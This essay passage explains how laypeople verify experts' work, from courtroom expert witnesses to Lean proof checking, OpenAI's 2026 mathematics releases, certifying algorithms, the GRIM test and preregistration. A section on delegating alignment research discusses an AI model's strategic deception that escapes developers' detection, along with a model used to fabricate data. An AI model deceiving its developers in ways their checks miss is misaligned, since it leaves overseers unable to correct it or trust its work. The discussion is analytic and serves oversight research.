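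Liability has a similar limit. It protects buyers against undertreatment because the fault is still there for someone to see, but a patient given an unnecessary filling has no obvious sign that anything is wrong. Guerrero argues that paying experts by results also requires an outcome that laypeople can observe. A lawyer paid a share of the client's winnings has a reason to try hard, and the client can see whether the case was won. In a story Guerrero repeats, Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing computers for the year 2000 had to be on a flight at midnight when that year began. In a medical negligence case, another doctor often has to say whether the treatment was acceptable, so experts are again judging their own profession.

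Rewarding the wrong outcome can also make matters worse. Guerrero gives the example of executives who commit fraud to raise the share price because their pay depends on it.

### Expert witnesses in court

Jurors have fewer ways to check an expert than customers do. They can't ask for a third opinion or, as Goldman notes, look up a witness's track record. American courts therefore try to keep unreliable experts away from them. After the 1923 Frye decision, federal courts admitted scientific testimony only if experts in the field generally accepted the principle behind it. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court gave trial judges a wider role in screening testimony, telling them to consider whether a theory can be tested, how often the method gives wrong results, whether the work has been peer reviewed, and whether the field accepts it. No single criterion is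 necessary or sufficient.

Two of these criteria, peer review and general acceptance, rely on other experts' opinions. The other two require trial judges to evaluate the science themselves, and most appear poorly prepared to do so. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

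*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether trial judges notice bad science. Florida judges received a description of an expert's study that was either sound or had one of three flaws. The flaws were a missing control group (people who did not receive the treatment), groups that differed in some way besides the treatment, and a researcher who knew who was in which group and might have influenced the results. Overall, the flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would let the jury hear the evidence.

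In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave a similar task to 248 people eligible for jury service, who did only slightly better. They rated the expert's evidence lower when the study had no control group, but they didn't notice a confound or experimenter bias. All three are standard errors taught in introductory research methods courses, and nobody had tried to hide them, so a malicious expert could choose flaws that are much harder to spot.

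In Daubert, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony that the trial judge had admitted. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested opposing evidence in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. The transcript then included either no reply, general testimony from a prosecution expert, or a prosecution expert's criticism of the first expert's methods.

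Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony convicted more often, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods. They had become more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at recognising the flawed research. Such general scepticism leads jurors to reject more flawed testimony, but also more sound testimony. Suppose jurors at first rely on 60% of sound testimony and 60% of flawed testimony. If an opposing expert made them more discerning, they might still rely on 60% of the sound testimony but only 20% of the flawed. If he only made them more sceptical, both figures might fall to 40%.

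Rival experts helped people more in the experiments with hidden stories. One possible reason is that a debater could point to a sentence in the story that the judge understood at once. An expert who tells jurors that a study has no control group also has to explain why this matters, and his opponent can say that it doesn't.

The parties also choose their own witnesses. If only one expert in 50 accepts a theory, a lawyer who needs such an expert can usually find one, and the jury sees one expert on each side. Guerrero suggests choosing witnesses at random from a public database of experts. A court that asked a hundred experts chosen this way would learn that only about two accept the theory. The database would record each expert's qualifications, past successes and signs of dishonesty, such as faking data, refusing to share methods or giving whatever opinion a client pays for.

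Anyone could add information to an expert's entry, and others could dispute it. Guerrero admits that a neutral organisation would have to check the entries and find funding that doesn't corrupt it. Random selection also wouldn't help if all the experts in a field had the same bias. A consumer could use the database to look up one adviser, though she would learn more about his past than about the advice he is giving her.

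### Can non-experts hire experts?

Some AI researchers hope to have AI models do the research needed to make more capable models safe. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this will usually fail for the same reason that people fail when they hire experts in subjects they don't understand. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible.

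Wentworth sees three difficulties. The client doesn't know what to ask for. She also can't tell experts from charlatans, which itself takes some expertise. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argues that a company can't get beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, since managers without taste won't recognise one. Finally, the client may not notice that she has failed. People usually improve by seeing what went wrong and fixing it, but she can't do this if everything looks right to her. Wentworth concludes that people who want AI models to do this research should first learn more about the subject themselves.

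Jonathan Paulson replied to the essay that this argument "proves way too much". Apple's chief executive couldn't design an iPhone alone, and Boeing's couldn't design an aeroplane, yet both companies sell products that work. Most white-collar jobs involve doing work for someone who couldn't do all of it, and Paulson thinks this succeeds because checking work is often easier than producing it. He also pointed out that the people using an AI model's safety research would be AI researchers and engineers, who already use ideas from other laboratories and would have a much easier time than a random layperson.

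Wentworth answered that he was describing what usually happens, not something inevitable, and offered other explanations for the successes. Often the buyer could have done the work, or only wants to impress other non-experts, or is buying a standard product such as a simple will. Other experts can also notice bad work when clients can't. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

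He contrasted this with an uncle who hired someone to write an app for his septic-tank business and got a slow, buggy program. The uncle could see that it was bad, but he had trouble fixing the problem because he couldn't tell which developer would have done better.

DirectedEvolution, another participant in the discussion, proposed that a non-expert can hand over work successfully under three conditions: she can see whether the project succeeded, she can offer a clear and sufficient reward, and some group of experts can do the work. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets, because he could see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Louis XV of France could have paid any price for a smallpox vaccine, but in his time nobody had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

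Wentworth returned to the question in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He claims that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could easily be, in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a chair and desk may hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts hours later, he doesn't connect the pain with the furniture. Manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem, since it doesn't affect sales.

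Several readers replied that Wentworth had confused two claims, since checking can be easier than producing without being easy. Someone who can't make a water bottle can still see that one doesn't leak, and a chair with a hidden fault may be far better than any she could build. Wentworth accepted that buyers can usually get the qualities they can check, but he thinks the important qualities they can't check become the main obstacle once the others are taken care of.

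For auditing, the second claim matters more. Checking a fund is easier than building one, but that is little help to a consumer who isn't trying to build one. The examples of successful outsourcing also involve sellers who mostly want their products to work. A chair manufacturer neglects hidden faults because fixing them doesn't pay, while a malicious expert looks for places to hide faults.

### Why hired experts mostly behave

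How reassuring Paulson's examples are depends on why those arrangements succeed. Large companies are not laypeople in the relevant sense. A chief executive who can't assess an aeroplane part employs engineers who can, and she can compare their opinions. She still has to find engineers she can trust, but she doesn't have to evaluate each supplier alone, as a consumer without such staff does.

Competition, repeat business and punishment also help, but only if somebody notices bad work. Phone makers compete on qualities buyers can see, such as whether a phone makes calls and is easy to use. Dentists in Zurich competed for patients who couldn't tell an honest recommendation from a dishonest one. In that situation, competition may reward the friendliest or cheapest dentist.

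The penalty needed to deter a dishonest expert depends on the chance of catching him. Suppose a mechanic earns £200 from an unnecessary repair and would lose £2,000 in fines and future business if anyone found out. If he cares only about money, he will cheat whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. If one customer in 20 is an undercover tester who always catches him, and nobody else does, the penalty has to exceed £4,000 to deter him. If there are no testers and customers can't detect the cheating, no penalty is large enough to deter him.

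By the same reasoning, an expert may tell a single lie if it earns him more than his reputation is worth. An adviser who expects to earn £50,000 from honest clients over the rest of his career may give that up for a fraud worth £500,000.

AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but like the mechanic's customers, they can penalise only what someone notices. In the discussion of his 2024 essay, Wentworth argued that a single property can make delegation unsafe if it is both essential and hard to verify, giving strategic deception as an example. One reply was that developers can detect some forms of deception, and could then stop using the training methods that produce them. This would protect developers only if the methods that produce deception they can't detect also tend to produce deception they can.

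## Tools already used to check experts' work: proof checkers and data tests

A mechanic can get away with an unnecessary repair because the customer has no way to test whether her car needed it. Other experts leave a written record that people can test with a computer or simple arithmetic. Mathematicians, programmers and scientists already use several such tests, some of which require no knowledge of the subject.

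### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm a proof for a reader who can't follow it. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean turns the proof into a record of every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from a fixed set of rules.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows what these steps look like. The whole numbers start at 0, and S(n) means the number after n. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof goes like this:

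1. 2 is S(1), so by the second rule 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1).
2. 1 is S(0), so by the second rule 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0).
3. By the first rule, 2 + 0 = 2.
4. So 2 + 2 is the number after the number after 2, which is 4.

Someone who had never heard of numbers could check this by matching patterns, and the kernel checks proofs with millions of steps in much the same way. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

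The kernel checks every step, so it catches even a single false one, which a spot check could miss. The reader can run the check on her own computer years later, without having to question the author as she would in an interactive proof.

### What the reader still has to trust

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. The reader still has to consider four other things:

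- **The statement.** It may not mean what the author claims it means.
- **The definitions.** A familiar word in the statement may have an unfamiliar definition in another file.
- **The axioms.** These are the facts that the proof assumes, and an author could add one that assumes the result. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, allows only Lean's three standard axioms in the proofs people submit.
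- **The checker.** The kernel may contain a mistake. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. A second kernel by different programmers makes it less likely that a false proof will get through.

A computer can do most of the work on the last two, but it can't tell what the reader wanted to know. Suppose the financial adviser promises his client a machine-checked proof that her fund can never lose money. He gives her this theorem:

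`theorem never_loses (before after : ℕ) : 0 ≤ after - before`

In words, whatever the fund was worth before and after, the gain is at least zero. Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem is true. But the symbol ℕ restricts the statement to whole numbers from 0 upwards, and for these Lean defines subtracting a larger number from a smaller one as 0. If the fund falls from £100 to £70, the "gain" is 0, not −30. If the adviser had written ℤ, which includes negative numbers, the statement would have been false and the kernel would have rejected any proof of it. To catch this, the client would have to notice the ℕ and know what it meant.

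In real projects, the statement may depend on many definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a theorem about Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, that depends on 227 linked items. A tool narrowed these to 14 whose meaning a person needed to check. A mathematician who knows Lean could read 14 definitions in an afternoon, but the adviser's client couldn't.

Even experts who are trying to be faithful make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement, but AI models later found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another seven, the models found that the published theorem was false as printed, usually because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. A larger collection of 3,604 formal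 statements has needed 511 corrections so far.

Writing the proofs was faster than writing the statements. Within seven weeks of the release, developers of AI provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the checking will consist of reading statements.

A suspiciously easy proof can reveal a bad statement. *OpenFrontiers* gave each of its 200 benchmark statements to two AI reviewers. One compared the statement with its source, and the other tried to prove or refute the statement by exploiting loopholes. The adviser's theorem would fail the second review, because Lean can prove it in one step.

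### What happened with OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was providing Lean proofs for many of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*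 (2026) credits outside experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

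When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. They were less worried about the result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, and someone had already repeated the check. A mathematician who understands those nine lines can accept the result without reading the 199-page paper.

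Other results depend on papers that nobody had yet confirmed. For example, a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers in the release. An error in either paper could invalidate the argument, just as the sign error spread to two further papers.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, which makes them harder to read. The figure for Lean's standard library was 13%. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) relied on labels and didn't run the code. It listed 19 of the 38 groups of results it examined as having their main result formalised, but warns against reading this as 19 completed inspections.

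### When the checked proof is not the written one

A Lean proof can establish the right theorem without verifying the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

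They found similar differences in OpenAI's most prominent result. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and published a paper and a Lean proof. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean result needs five and therefore proves less. In another, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

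Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore check the formal statement and ignore the paper. But if she wants to use the paper's methods or intermediate results, the Lean proof gives her no assurance about them.

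Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't mean that a mathematician will struggle with a nine-line statement.

Without a formal proof, readers have to rely on reviewers, and reviewers miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a reviewing tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints after the company's own review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. An early draft of another AI-assisted proof had passed twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models before the tool found an error in it.

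Readers can do even less when they can't see the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it. For now, outsiders can judge the claim only by the reputations of the company and the committee.

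### Answers that come with a certificate

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher had a program that tested whether a network could be drawn without any lines crossing. A user sent them such a drawing of a network for which the program had answered no. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that programs should justify their answers. A certifying algorithm does this by returning each answer with a certificate, which is evidence that a person or a much simpler program can check.

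Suppose a wedding planner has 200 guests, two dining rooms and a list of pairs of guests who have quarrelled. She asks a program whether she can divide the guests between the rooms without putting any of these pairs together. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the room plan, and she checks it against her list.

If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, and the last with the first. For example, the program might name Ann, Bob, Cara, Dan and Eve. If Ann goes in the first room, Bob has to go in the second, Cara in the first, Dan in the second and Eve in the first, which puts Eve with Ann, with whom she has quarrelled. The planner only has to find these five pairs on her list to know that no arrangement of the 200 guests will work.

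One of these two certificates always exists, so the planner can reject any answer that comes without one. Even a malicious programmer can't make her accept a false answer. He can only withhold a valid certificate, and then she knows to look for another program. However, the certificate covers only the list she supplied, so the check won't reveal whether the bride's brother gave her a false one.

Many questions have a short certificate for one answer but no known short certificate for the other. A salesman can prove that a route of under 500 kilometres through 100 towns exists by showing it to his manager. If he says that no such route exists, nobody knows a general way for him to prove it to her briefly. Some certificates are also so long that only a computer can check them. In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues settled a question about whole numbers with a computer-generated proof of about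 200 terabytes.

### Averages that can't be right

Scientific papers rarely come with certificates, but readers can sometimes show that the numbers in them are impossible. Suppose a psychologist reports that 20 people rated a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 is 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give averages of 3.45 and 3.50, so 20 ratings can't average 3.47.

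Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017) called this method the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They looked at 260 psychology papers and found 71 that they could test. About half of those contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers, received it for nine, and found at least one reporting error in each.

An impossible average shows that the report is wrong, but not why. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 ratings could add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. The psychologist may have forgotten to mention the missing answer.

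The test is good at catching people who don't know about it and invent averages. With 20 participants, only 20 of the 100 decimal endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so an invented average has about a 20% chance of passing. The chance that ten invented averages all pass is about one in ten million. But a fraudster who knows about the test can invent 20 ratings and calculate their average, which will always pass. With 100 or more participants, every average to two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect any invented averages.

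### What individual records reveal

Invented data are easier to detect if the reader can see them. In a study published in 2021, John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. For some he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and for the others only the manuscript. He looked for signs of invented data, such as duplicated blocks of numbers and impossible values.

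| What Carlisle could see | Trials | Trials in which he found false data | Trials he considered fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patients' records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Only the manuscript | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups weren't alike, because the journal sometimes asked for records when a trial already looked suspicious. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if false data were only a quarter as common in the second group, about 41 of those trials would have contained some, but Carlisle found false data in six. The figures also depend on Carlisle's judgement alone, and he couldn't always tell fraud from incompetence.

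A fraudster who expects someone to examine the records has to invent convincing ones, which is harder than inventing averages. In 2023, Andrea Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4 create a false dataset that favoured one kind of eye surgery over another. Two specialists who examined it at the request of the journal *Nature* found that too many patients' ages ended in 7 or 8, and that each patient's eye measurements before and after surgery were unrelated.

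That model is now old, and someone who knew about these checks could ask a newer one for data that would pass them. Fraudsters can also alter a few records in a genuine dataset. As with tests of forecasters, investigators do better if the fraudster can't predict which test they will use. A journal can at least require the records before it publishes a trial, but an ordinary reader can't demand them.

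### Running the analysis again

If researchers publish their data and code, anyone with the right software can rerun the analysis and see whether it gives the published numbers. This takes some computing skill but little knowledge of the subject. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) organised checks of 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors.

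A study can be reproducible and wrong because a rerun repeats the original mistakes. If the code counts some patients twice, the rerun will too. A rerun catches an expert who invented the results or changed them after the analysis, but not one who falsified the data before the analysis or put a subtle flaw in the code. Reading the code may not reveal the flaw either, as Shenoy and colleagues found with AI research projects.

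A rerun also doesn't show how many other analyses the researchers tried. Suppose a drug has no effect and they test it on 20 independent outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

They can publish the one success with honest data and correct code, and every number will survive a rerun.

Selection of this kind is harmless in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. A machine-checked proof is just as good however many attempts failed before it. But scientists who tested 4,000 useless drugs at the 5% level would expect about 200 to appear to work by chance.

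### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration deals with selection by having researchers file a dated plan with a public registry before they collect data. The plan states what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so a reader can compare it with the paper. The registry commits researchers to their plan early, as the digital fingerprint does in Chen and colleagues' protocol.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 of 25 did. One would expect this drop if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, though other things may also have changed, such as the quality of the treatment that control patients received.

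The plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58 that they thought needed correcting, such as missing outcomes or undeclared new ones. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The comparison mostly involves reading two lists, which a careful layperson could do.

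A malicious researcher can run the study first and then register the plan as if the data didn't exist yet. He can also register an honest plan and then falsify the data to fit it. Preregistration therefore works best against people who bend their analysis towards the result they want, and does much less against outright fraud.

### Arguments these tools don't reach

All of these tools work only if the expert can't change the claim once checking begins and doesn't control the check. The adviser's proof that the fund never loses money fails the first condition because he chose what "gain" meant. His client would have been safer if she had got the formal statement from someone she trusted and asked the adviser to prove it. Lean's public leaderboard works roughly this way. Its organisers review the problems first, and software then verifies the solutions people submit.

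The consumer can use some of these tools on the adviser's forty pages. She can rerun his spreadsheet and confirm that £10,000 growing at 7% a year becomes about £38,700 after 20 years. If he had assumed 5%, the result would have been about £26,500, and the arithmetic would have been just as correct. She could make him record his forecast with a third party, but she would have to wait years to learn whether 7% was right.

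Strategic advice is also hard to check. If a consultant advises a company to enter a new market, the directors can check the cost and sales figures behind the advice. But they can't see how the next five years would have gone without it, so even afterwards they may not know whether it was good.

Suppose a doctor has to weigh two small trials that favour a treatment against one large trial that finds no benefit. He could write down a rule, such as weighting each trial in proportion to its number of patients, and a computer could confirm that he had followed it. But another doctor might reasonably give less weight to the large trial because its patients were older, and no proof checker can determine which of them is right.
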